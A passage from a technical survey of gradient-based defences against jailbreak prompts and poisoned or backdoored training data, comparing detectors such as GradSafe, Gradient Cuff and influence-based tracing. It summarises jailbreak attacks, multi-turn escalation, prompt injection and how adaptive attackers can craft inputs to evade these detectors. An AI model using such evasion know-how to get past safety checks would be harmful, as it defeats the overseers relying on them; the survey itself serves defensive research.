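Gradients did better than WildGuard on one dataset and worse on the other, XSTest-Response. Pan and colleagues attribute WildGuard's lead there to the dataset's explicit harm, which is the kind WildGuard was trained to recognise. When the models were retrained without the 100 top-ranked examples, attack success was lower with gradient filtering than with WildGuard on both datasets and for both models tested. But the tests used only 20 or 30 prompts, and the results differed by one to four prompts.

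The anchors in this experiment were planted examples, and the other planted examples came from the same source. A real attacker could use more varied examples. An attacker who knew the defender's anchors could also choose poisoned examples whose gradients differ from those of the anchors, or add text that pulls the gradient in another direction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could manipulate the scores to hide unsafe data. None of the experiments in this section included such an attacker. This limitation does not apply to the results for unplanted data, since nobody designed that data to avoid detection.

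### Behaviour for which the defender has no examples

Anchor-based screening can only find data that resembles the anchors. A training example whose gradient is perpendicular to theirs scores zero, even if it is harmful in another way. A screen built on answers to dangerous requests therefore cannot be relied on to catch data that teaches a model to flatter users, or that plants a backdoor for inserting faults into code. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since they tested general safety with one set of anchors and did not test specific behaviours such as sycophancy.

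The anchors don't have to match the harmful behaviour exactly. Screening with the ten anchors about illegal activities found data that made a model comply with many other kinds of harmful request. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that scores based on half of their test questions worked as well as scores based on all of them. But these tests cover only one broad kind of misbehaviour, so they don't show how well an anchor set works for other kinds.

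For emergent misalignment, the anchors came from models that were already misaligned. A defender can use the method this way to investigate a known failure, but before training, they have to guess which failures to look for.

Xiao and Aranguri found the fault in OLMo 2 without such a guess. They gave ordinary user prompts to the model before and after its last stage of training, and recorded how the activations differed between the old and new responses. They then grouped prompts and training pairs that had similar patterns. Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as putting headings in bold. Another contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, along with the mislabelled pairs that had taught it to do so. A person still had to read the groups to see which ones mattered. The approach also requires a trained model and prompts that bring out the change. It would miss a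 backdoor with a rare trigger, because the responses to ordinary prompts would stay the same.

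## Recognising jailbreak prompts from their gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs every prompt with the same short reply, "Sure", to compute a loss before the model has answered. It then compares the resulting gradient with those of known unsafe prompts, much as anchor-based screening compares training examples with known harmful answers. The format of the answer strongly affected the gradients in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but it cannot affect GradSafe's score because the reply never changes.

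### How GradSafe scores a prompt

The defender prepares a reference once for each model and then uses it to check every new prompt:

1. Take two unsafe and two safe prompts, pair each with "Sure", and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. Xie and colleagues' unsafe prompts ask for fake news and, through a jailbreak template, for pornography. The safe ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.
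2. Cut each weight matrix's gradient into its rows and columns. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 2,498,560 slices.
3. For each slice, average the two unsafe gradients to form a reference, and compute the cosine of all four gradients with it. Keep the slice if the mean cosine of the unsafe prompts exceeds that of the safe prompts by more than 1.
4. To check a new prompt, pair it with "Sure", compute its gradient, and average its cosines with the reference over all the slices kept. Flag the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

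About 200,000 slices pass the test in step 3. Xie and colleagues call the parameters in them safety-critical.

A gap of more than 1 is a strict condition because no cosine exceeds 1, so the safe gradients' average cosine with the reference must be negative. Even unrelated gradients could produce a gap of about 0.71. Each unsafe gradient is part of the reference, so two unrelated unsafe gradients of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average, while unrelated safe gradients would have cosines near 0.

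Two gradients can point away from each other even though both make the same word more likely. In a layer inside the network, row $i$ of one token's gradient is $\delta_i x$, where $\delta$ is the error signal from the layers above and $x$ is the layer's input. If a single token dominates, the cosine between the same row for two prompts is

$$\cos(\delta_i x,\ \delta'_i x') = \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i\,\delta'_i)\,\cos(x, x').$$

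When the inputs are similar, the cosine is negative if producing "Sure" requires unit $i$ to become more active after one prompt and less active after the other. By slicing the matrices, GradSafe can pick out the units for which this happens.

### Why unsafe prompts should share a direction

Xie and colleagues' explanation is that making "Sure" more likely after an unsafe prompt means undoing the model's safety training, which takes similar changes whatever the prompt asks for. To see how this could work, suppose a reply can start with only three words, "Sure", "Sorry" or "Here". A safety-trained model might give them the probabilities (0.02, 0.95, 0.03) after one unsafe prompt, (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) after another, and (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) after a safe one. With "Sure" as the target, the error vectors of the two unsafe prompts have a cosine of almost exactly 1, while those of the first unsafe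 prompt and the safe one have a cosine of 0.58.

If this explanation is right, GradSafe should fail on a model without safety training, and it does. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, its AUPRC was 93.6% with the chat version of Llama-2 and 57.4% with the version that had only been pretrained, compared with 44.4% for chance.

More surprisingly, AUPRC was still 91.4% when the reply was "I'm Sorry" instead of "Sure", but only 68.7% with the neutral reply "I". Xie and colleagues argue that an explicit refusal engages the same parameters as explicit compliance. But a training step towards "I'm Sorry" would not undo any safety training, so their explanation for the shared direction must be incomplete. Perhaps GradSafe mainly detects whether the model is about to refuse, which would affect the gradient for either reply. No experiment has compared GradSafe with the model's probability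 of refusing, which can be measured without a gradient.

A related signal does not require gradients. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, put an affirmative instruction before the prompt and measure how confident the model is in the first token of its reply. They report that this separates jailbreak prompts from harmless ones with almost no extra computation.

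If GradSafe responds to an impending refusal, it will probably flag harmless prompts that the model would wrongly refuse and miss jailbreaks that get the model to comply.

### Original results and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on XSTest and on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. They compared it with three commercial moderation services, two chat models asked whether each prompt was safe, and Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to recognise unsafe content.

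| Detector | ToxicChat precision | ToxicChat recall | ToxicChat AUPRC | XSTest precision | XSTest recall | XSTest AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.5% | 14.5% | 60.4% | 87.8% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Perspective | 61.4% | 14.8% | 48.7% | 83.5% | 33.0% | 71.3% |
| Azure | 55.9% | 63.4% | – | 67.3% | 70.0% | – |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 47.5% | 83.1% | – | 87.8% | 97.0% | – |
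| Llama-2, asked directly | 24.1% | 82.2% | – | 50.9% | 99.0% | – |
| Llama Guard | 74.4% | 39.6% | 63.5% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| GradSafe | 75.3% | 66.7% | 75.5% | 85.6% | 95.0% | 93.6% |

GradSafe had the highest AUPRC on both datasets, although GPT-4 had a slightly better F1 on XSTest. GradSafe's lead on ToxicChat depended on selecting slices of the gradient. When it used the cosine of the whole gradient instead, its AUPRC fell to 63.3%, about the same as Llama Guard's.

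Detection performance also depends on the choice of unsafe reference prompts. When Xie and colleagues drew pairs of these prompts at random from a pool of ten, AUPRC on XSTest averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Using all ten gave 93.2%. Changing the safe reference prompts made almost no difference.

XSTest includes harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that are written to resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. GradSafe's precision and recall imply that it caught 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts and flagged about 32 of the 250 safe ones, or 13%. When Xie and colleagues prompted Llama-2 to judge the prompts directly, it classified about 191 of the safe ones as unsafe. Llama-2's gradients therefore separate safe from unsafe prompts much better than its answers do.

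In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much sensitive subjects increase false alarms. They set each detector's threshold on ordinary instructions and tested it on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. GradSafe's false alarm rate rose from 4% to 9%. Giving the detector examples of such prompts in advance reduced the rate only to 8%, and its recall on one type of attack fell from 71% to 67%.

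### Gradient Cuff

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses a gradient that measures how sensitive the model's refusal is to small changes in the prompt, rather than how the parameters would have to change.

They define the refusal loss of a prompt $x$ as

$$\phi(x) = 1 - p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model's response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". A prompt that the model always refuses has a refusal loss of 0, and one that it always answers has a refusal loss of 1. To estimate the loss, Gradient Cuff generates $N$ responses and takes the share without a refusal phrase, $f(x)$.

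Searching for phrases gives a yes or no, which has no derivative, so Gradient Cuff estimates the gradient by sampling. It adds the same small random vector to the embedding of every token (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) and measures how the refusal loss changes. Repeating this for $P$ random vectors $u_1, \dots, u_P$ gives

$$\hat g(x) \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i ,$$

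where $\mu = 0.02$ sets the size of the change.

The detector first rejects any prompt for which $f(x)$ is below 0.5, meaning that the model refuses more than half of the time. It then rejects any remaining prompt for which the norm of $\hat g(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The defender uses harmless prompts to set this threshold so that false refusals stay below a chosen rate, which is 5% in the main tests.

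Hu and colleagues tested six attacks, each with 100 harmful requests, as well as 100 harmless prompts from a public chatbot site. The table shows the share of prompts refused.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (an optimised string of tokens) | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN (automated search for readable text) | 84.2% | 49.2% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 77.0% | 69.4% |
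| TAP (rewriting with a wider search) | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 encoding | 80.2% | 100% |
| Translation into other languages | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average over the attacks | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts | 2.2% | 3.4% |

These figures include refusals by the model itself. Without the gradient step, the average refusal rate for attacks was 69.8% on Llama-2 and 29.6% on Vicuna. The gradient step therefore added 18.5 and 44.7 percentage points, while false refusals rose by only 1.0 and 2.6 points. A newer version of Llama Guard refused 76.0% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 77.3% on Vicuna, with 4% false refusals, so it did slightly better than Gradient Cuff on Vicuna.

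The reported norms reveal what the gradient step measures in practice. Ten random vectors in Llama-2's 4,096-dimensional embedding space each have a length of about 64 and are nearly perpendicular. If the estimate is an average over the ten directions, the largest norm it can reach is

$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{0.02}\cdot 64\sqrt{10} \approx 1{,}012.$$

The median GCG prompt on Llama-2 had a gradient norm of 1,013, the maximum possible. A prompt reaches this maximum only if the refusal loss changes by 1 in every direction. So for at least half of these prompts, the model complied every time with the original and refused every time after a small random change to the embeddings.

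So for these prompts, Gradient Cuff tests whether random noise breaks the jailbreak. A jailbreak written in fluent language may survive noise better than an optimised string. That would fit the results, where detection rates were lowest for two attacks that produce readable text, AutoDAN on Vicuna and PAIR on Llama-2.

### Later comparisons with activation detectors

Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with activation-based detectors on four models and ten attacks. One such detector, HiddenDetect, measures how closely a prompt's internal states match a direction associated with refusal. Their own detector, MTK, compares how close a prompt's internal state at each layer is to those of harmless and harmful reference prompts. The table shows AUROC averaged over the attacks.

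| Model | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff | HiddenDetect | MTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.3% | 64.7% | 77.6% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.2% | 43.2% | 58.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.3% | 60.0% | 78.9% | 95.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.0% | 66.8% | 89.5% | 92.3% |

GradSafe performed best on Llama-2, the model on which Xie and colleagues had developed it, and worse than chance on Mistral and Vicuna. Its results were most extreme on SAA, an attack that optimises the prompt by random search, where its AUROC was 88.6% on Llama-2 but 6.5% on Llama-3, 4.3% on Mistral and 1.2% on Vicuna. On Vicuna, nearly every SAA prompt therefore scored lower than nearly every harmless prompt. This could happen if GradSafe responds to upcoming refusals and the attack has already made the model likely to comply, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

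Gradient Cuff's low scores are harder to explain. In the earlier OR-Bench test, it caught 90% of GCG prompts while flagging 12% of the harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. A detector with those rates must have an AUROC of at least 79% on the same data. Yet in the larger comparison, its AUROC for GCG on Llama-2 was 57.0%. That comparison also used harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which may have caused more false alarms. Alternatively, its two-step decision may not translate well into the single score that AUROC requires.

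MTK had an advantage in these tests because its 1,600 reference prompts included some from OR-Bench, which also supplied some of the harmless test prompts, and some from AdvBench, which supplied all of the harmful requests behind the attacks. HiddenDetect is a better comparison for GradSafe. GradSafe did better than HiddenDetect on the two Llama models but worse on the other two. Attackers who knew the detector and designed their prompts to evade it reduced GradSafe's recall to 12% on Llama-2 and zero on Vicuna.

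*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested GradSafe on models that accept images as well as text. GradSafe's AUROC was 75.4% on LLaVA and 72.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 90.1% and 79.9% for HiddenDetect. On LLaVA, GradSafe caught 96.9% of attacks but also flagged 64.9% of harmless inputs. The paper's two new detectors, KCD and MCD, had AUROCs between 96% and 99% at their best layers. Both measure whether the model's internal representation of an input is closer to those of known harmless examples or known malicious ones.

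KCD and MCD learned from about 2,000 labelled examples, whereas GradSafe used four reference prompts. The tests included a type of attack absent from the training data, so the new detectors had not simply memorised the attacks. But their lead reflects the labelled data as well as the use of activations, and the comparison did not include a version of GradSafe trained on the same examples. Xie and colleagues had already raised GradSafe's AUPRC on ToxicChat from 75.5% to 81.6% by training a logistic regression on its cosines.

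HiddenDetect's lead over GradSafe also depended on the test. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, with a single source of harmless inputs, GradSafe had an AUROC of 85.1% on LLaVA and HiddenDetect had 80.5%. Activation detectors trained on labelled examples have the strongest results so far, but without such training, neither activations nor gradients are consistently better.

### Jailbreaks spread over a conversation

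Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several turns, so that no single message states it openly. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to groups of consecutive user messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring group. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 537 human-written jailbreak conversations.

With groups of three messages, AUROC was 98.4% when the harmless conversations were synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. It fell to 76.1% when they came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic chats flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the WildChat conversations.

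Conversation length could explain part of this. The synthetic chats mostly had two user messages, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. If each group had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the rate would be 10% for two groups and 30% for seven. But even when Sheta and colleagues scored each conversation only once, as a single text, false alarms still jumped from 15.3% to 90.7%, so length cannot be the main reason. The content of real conversations matters more. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, which Sheta and colleagues kept in the harmless set because they are part of real traffic.

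GradSafe worked best when it scored each message separately, with an AUROC of 81.0%, compared with 73.8% when it scored the whole conversation. Even then, it caught only 51% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 10%. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless text around the important message dilutes its gradient. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, scoring the whole conversation worked best, with an AUROC of only 59.1%.

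GradSafe could not detect Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. For 149 successful attacks, AUROC was 50.2% with single messages and 30.5% with groups of three. The user's messages were often more formal and neutral than those in ordinary conversations, and the harmful content appeared only in the model's replies, which GradSafe did not process. Llama Guard 3 did even worse than GradSafe when given only the user's messages, with an AUROC of 14.8% for groups of three, so the failure is not specific to gradients. KCD and MCD also initially failed on multi-turn attacks, but improved greatly after training on five to ten examples.

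### What each detector needs

*SoK*, a survey of safeguards against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), classes GradSafe and Gradient Cuff as methods that need access to the model's internals. Gradient Cuff needs no weight gradients, but it has to alter the token embeddings.

| Detector | Access | Work for each prompt | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | Weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Two unsafe and two safe prompts |
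| Gradient Cuff | Embedding layer | Up to 110 generated responses | Harmless prompts to set the threshold |
| KCD and MCD | Internal states | One forward pass and a small calculation | About 2,000 labelled prompts |

Checking a prompt before the model answers makes the user wait longer. Gradient Cuff raised the average time per prompt on Vicuna from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds, even though the model generated the extra responses in parallel. The detector can stop after ten responses if the model mostly refuses, but this rarely happens with harmless prompts, so ordinary users nearly always wait for all 110.

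On LLaVA, KCD added 0.026 seconds and MCD 0.036 seconds to a 0.64-second forward pass, an increase of at most 5.5%. Xie and colleagues give no timings for GradSafe. A backward pass usually takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so GradSafe would probably add more than a second on the same model. For comparison, *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured about 0.04 seconds for a small text classifier and up to 8.6 seconds for a large language model that reasons about the prompt before judging it.

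Newer gradient methods build on the same ideas. According to Sheta and colleagues, SafeQuant uses gradients stored at lower precision. They also report that Gradient-Controlled Decoding compares a prompt's gradients for an accepting and a refusing reply, then intervenes in the first token of the answer. Wang and colleagues describe Token Highlighter, which computes a gradient norm for each prompt token to find those responsible for a jailbreak.

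In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Detecting these instructions may require a different reference from GradSafe's, which comes from openly harmful requests. A hidden instruction to forward an email, for example, contains nothing that a model would normally refuse, so there is no clear reason to expect it to match GradSafe's reference.

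## Influence scores: tracing a wrong output to training examples

When a deployed model produces a wrong output, the defender can trace it to the training data by finding out how the model would have behaved without each training example. Retraining without each example in turn would show this, but a dataset of 50,000 examples would take 50,000 training runs. Influence scores instead use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each example.

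### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the standard estimate from robust statistics. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss, $R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum the derivative is zero:

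$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, g(z) = 0.$$

At the old minimum, $\nabla R$ was zero. If the minimum has moved by a small amount $\Delta$, then $\nabla R$ at the new point is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Therefore

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g(z).$$

Removing $z$ takes away its weight of $1/n$, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ and the parameters move by $H^{-1}g(z)/n$. Let $q$ be the query, with the wrong output as its label. Its loss rises by about $1/n$ times

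$$I(z,q) = g(q)^\top H^{-1} g(z),$$

which is the influence score. A positive score means that the wrong output would become less likely without $z$, so $z$ supports it. (Koh and Liang use the opposite sign.)

The Hessian describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Moving the parameters along a sharply curved direction quickly raises the loss on other training examples, which limits how far any one example can move them. One example can move the parameters much further along a flat direction. The inverse Hessian therefore shrinks the part of a gradient that lies along sharply curved directions and enlarges the part along flat ones. If the loss curved equally in all directions, the influence score would rank examples exactly as the plain dot product does.

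The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum, that removing one example changes the parameters only slightly, and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with upward curvature in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. Their training usually stops short of a minimum, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so $H^{-1}$ may not exist or may reverse the sign of an effect. Koh and Liang therefore add a damping term $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. They tested this on an image network that had 2,616 parameters and had not fully converged. Across the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

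### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The training loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The query's gradient is $(1, 0.2)$.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with query | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
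| Poisoned | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| Clean | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The poisoned example's influence is $1\times0.1\times0.1 + 0.2\times10\times0.5 = 1.01$, and the clean example's is $1\times0.1\times0.5 = 0.05$. The dot product ranks the clean example first because its gradient and the query's are both large along the first parameter. But the rest of the training data tightly constrains that parameter, so removing the clean example would hardly change it. The poisoned example mainly affects the second parameter, which the rest of the data barely constrains.

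A backdoor could plausibly fit this pattern. No clean example contains the trigger, so clean examples do little to constrain the parameters that respond to it. Koh and Liang saw something similar when they used influence functions to build a poisoning attack. They attacked 591 test images separately, and for 335 of them, an invisible change to just one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction. Each change moved the training image in a direction along which the training data varied little.

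Damping weakens the correction for curvature. In the example above, the poisoned example ranks first only while $\lambda$ is below 3.2. With more damping, the ranking returns to that of the dot product.

Dhaliwal and Shintre's finding that the inverse Hessian hardly matters doesn't hold for every model. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative, when many of them actually did harm.

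Koh and Liang also used influence scores to trace an error whose cause they knew. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Three pushed the model towards the error and the fourth pushed against it. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed the cause, since 14 of its 127 input features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

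### Following the training path

The influence function uses only the finished model, and a poisoned example has a tiny gradient once the model has learned it. In principle, the inverse Hessian makes up for this. Suppose that a single parameter controls a two-class model's response to a trigger, that 1% of the data is poisoned, and that the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.9999 on the poisoned examples. Each poisoned example then has a gradient of size 0.0001, and the curvature is about $0.01 \times 0.0001 = 0.000001$. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives an effect of 100. But if damping of 0.001 is added to the curvature, the effect falls to about 0.1.

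TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, needs no Hessian and uses the whole course of training. In its ideal form, it records how much the loss on the query falls each time the model takes a step on $z$. If the model trains on one example at a time, these amounts add up over all training examples to exactly the total fall in the query's loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that training this way would be far too slow. In practice, TracIn adds up gradient dot products at a few saved checkpoints:

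$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; g_i(z)\cdot g_i(q),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that point in training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

When a model learns the poison early, the influence score can depend heavily on which checkpoints are used. Suppose the query carries the same trigger as a poisoned example and the attacker's label is class 2. Before the model learns the trigger, it predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for both, and the dot product of their error vectors is 1.94. Afterwards, it predicts (0.005, 0.99, 0.005) for both, and the dot product is 0.00015. With equal step sizes and internal states, the early checkpoint adds about 13,000 times as much to the score as the late one, so a defender who kept only late checkpoints would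 lose almost all of the score.

Garima and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, not during the erratic first steps. In their tests on handwritten digits, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training were closer to the step-by-step calculation than scores from the last checkpoint.

They also point out a weakness in measuring influence by removing one example. If the training set contains several near-copies of an example, deleting one may have no effect, even though the copies together are influential. This matters for poisoning because attackers often plant many similar examples. In the calculation with one trigger parameter, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 10% would cut each example's undamped effect from 100 to 10. TracIn instead credits each copy for the training steps taken on it.

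Adding up the influence of individual examples may not accurately estimate the effect of removing them together. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a whole group can change the parameters too much for a first-order approximation. Their second-order approximation matched the actual effects better in linear models.

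The main test of TracIn used CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed to the most plausible wrong class. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method that compares examples at the last layer. But Garima and colleagues ranked each image by its influence on itself, which depends only on its gradient norm at each checkpoint, so the test provides little evidence about tracing a particular output.

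### Correcting for the size of the gradient

Clean examples with large gradients can outrank poison even when the defender uses several checkpoints. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) demonstrated this with an experiment they deliberately made unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained with the zeros always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, while networks trained without them classified new zeros almost at random, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible for the "aeroplane" outputs.

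Yet none of the four existing methods tested, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently placed the zeros among the five most influential examples. Influence functions ranked frogs highest. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, and their gradients were correspondingly small.

For example, suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A clean example with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query has a dot product of 1. A poisoned example with a gradient of length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of only 0.09, even though its gradient is much closer in direction to the query's.

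Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction, called renormalisation, divides each gradient by its norm. Applied to TracIn, this gives a weighted sum of cosines, which they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

$$\text{GAS}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; \frac{g_i(z)\cdot g_i(q)}{\|g_i(z)\|\,\|g_i(q)\|}.$$

Dividing by the query's norm also matters, because it stops a single early checkpoint from dominating the sum. Late checkpoints can then contribute, since a gradient can keep its direction after its norm has become very small. In the test with the zeros, renormalisation improved AUPRC by a factor of up to 25, and GAS did best overall.

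Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that training examples with large gradients have large effects, but such examples tend to affect the model's predictions on many inputs. Dividing by the gradient norm favours examples whose effect is specific to the query, which is usually what a targeted attack requires.

A variant, GAS-L, normalises each layer's gradient separately. In one image network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the query's gradient norm, so normalising the whole gradient at once could hide a signal in the other layers.

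### Finding the target of an attack

A defender may suspect an attack without knowing which outputs it affects. Hammoudeh and Lowd's framework, FIT, searches a set of test cases for the likely target. It assumes that a few poisoned examples can change a prediction only if each has an unusually strong influence on it. Predictions for ordinary test cases depend on many weak influences.

For each test case, FIT computes the GAS scores $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of all the training examples and rescales them:

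$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \text{median}(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Here $Q$ measures the spread of the scores using the gaps between pairs of scores. A few extreme values distort the median and $Q$ much less than they distort the mean and standard deviation. FIT then takes the $\kappa$-th largest $\sigma_i$ as the test case's suspicion score. With 1,000 training examples and scores that follow a bell curve, the tenth-largest would be about 2.3. If 20 poisoned examples had scores of 8 or more, the tenth-largest would be at least 8. An attack with fewer than $\kappa$ poisoned examples is much harder to detect.

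Hammoudeh and Lowd tested four attacks:

- a backdoor in recordings of spoken digits, with a short burst of noise as the trigger;
- an image backdoor, with 150 poisoned examples out of 10,000;
- a text attack on a sentiment classifier with 125 million parameters, with 50 poisoned examples among about 67,000;
- a clean-label image attack on one chosen photograph, with 50 poisoned examples out of 25,000.

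FIT identified the targets almost perfectly in the first three. In the clean-label attack, its average AUPRC was above 0.8. Each trial had only one target, so AUPRC equals 1 divided by the target's rank. An average above 0.8 therefore means that the target ranked first in at least 60% of trials.

Once the defender has a target, FIT removes the training examples with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats until the target's prediction changes, so attack success on that target is zero by definition. The table shows what was needed to change the prediction when the defender started from one known target and used GAS.

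| Attack | Success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label image | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

In the image backdoor, these shares amount to about 131 poisoned images and 49 clean ones, a precision of 73%. The other inputs with the trigger are a better test of success than the chosen target. Attack success on those inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images, so one known target was enough to remove most of each backdoor.

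Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who optimised the clean-label images both to fool the model and to have low GAS scores. AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poison and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the target. The attacker estimated GAS from only four checkpoints because the optimisation needed so much memory, so an attacker with more computing power might do better.

The FIT paper predicts that the method will fail when poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because the poisoned examples would no longer be outliers. Most tests of GraCeFul and GradSentry use a 10% share, so those filters and FIT apply to different kinds of attack.

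### Delta-Influence

A defender can also change the query and see which influence scores change, rather than correct for large gradients. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li et al., 2026) starts from one misclassified test image, gives it a randomly chosen label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and recomputes the influence of every training example. The influence of poisoned examples drops sharply, which the paper calls influence collapse, while the influence of clean examples shows no consistent change.

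The method flags a training example if its influence falls by more than a set threshold for all, or usually all but one, of the altered versions of the image. The influence scores come from EK-FAC, an influence-function approximation used in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

The output-layer formula suggests why the method needs both changes. Suppose a triggered query image and a poisoned training example both have the prediction (0.005, 0.99, 0.005), where class 2 is the attacker's label. The dot product of their error vectors is $+0.00015$ if the query is labeled class 2 and $-0.015$ if it is labeled class 3. If we ignore the Hessian, changing the label therefore turns weak support into much stronger opposition. The same happens for clean training images of class 2 that resemble the query internally, because their error vectors are the same.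 Altering the picture should help separate the poisoned examples from these clean ones, since it may break the link with the trigger.

Results with only one of the two changes fit this explanation. For one backdoor on CIFAR-10, changing only the label gave 100% recall but 6.3% precision. Changing only the picture gave 26.4% recall and 28.9% precision. Making both changes gave 100% recall and 13.3% precision.

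Li and colleagues tested three attacks on a ResNet-18:

- BadNet, a standard backdoor with a visible patch in the corner of the image as its trigger.
- A frequency trigger, a backdoor that uses a faint pattern over the whole image instead.
- Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack based on gradient matching.

The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). Poisoned images made up between 0.25% and 1% of the CIFAR training sets. The table compares Delta-Influence with plain EK-FAC scores for the same query.

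| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC recall | EK-FAC precision | Delta-Influence recall | Delta-Influence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
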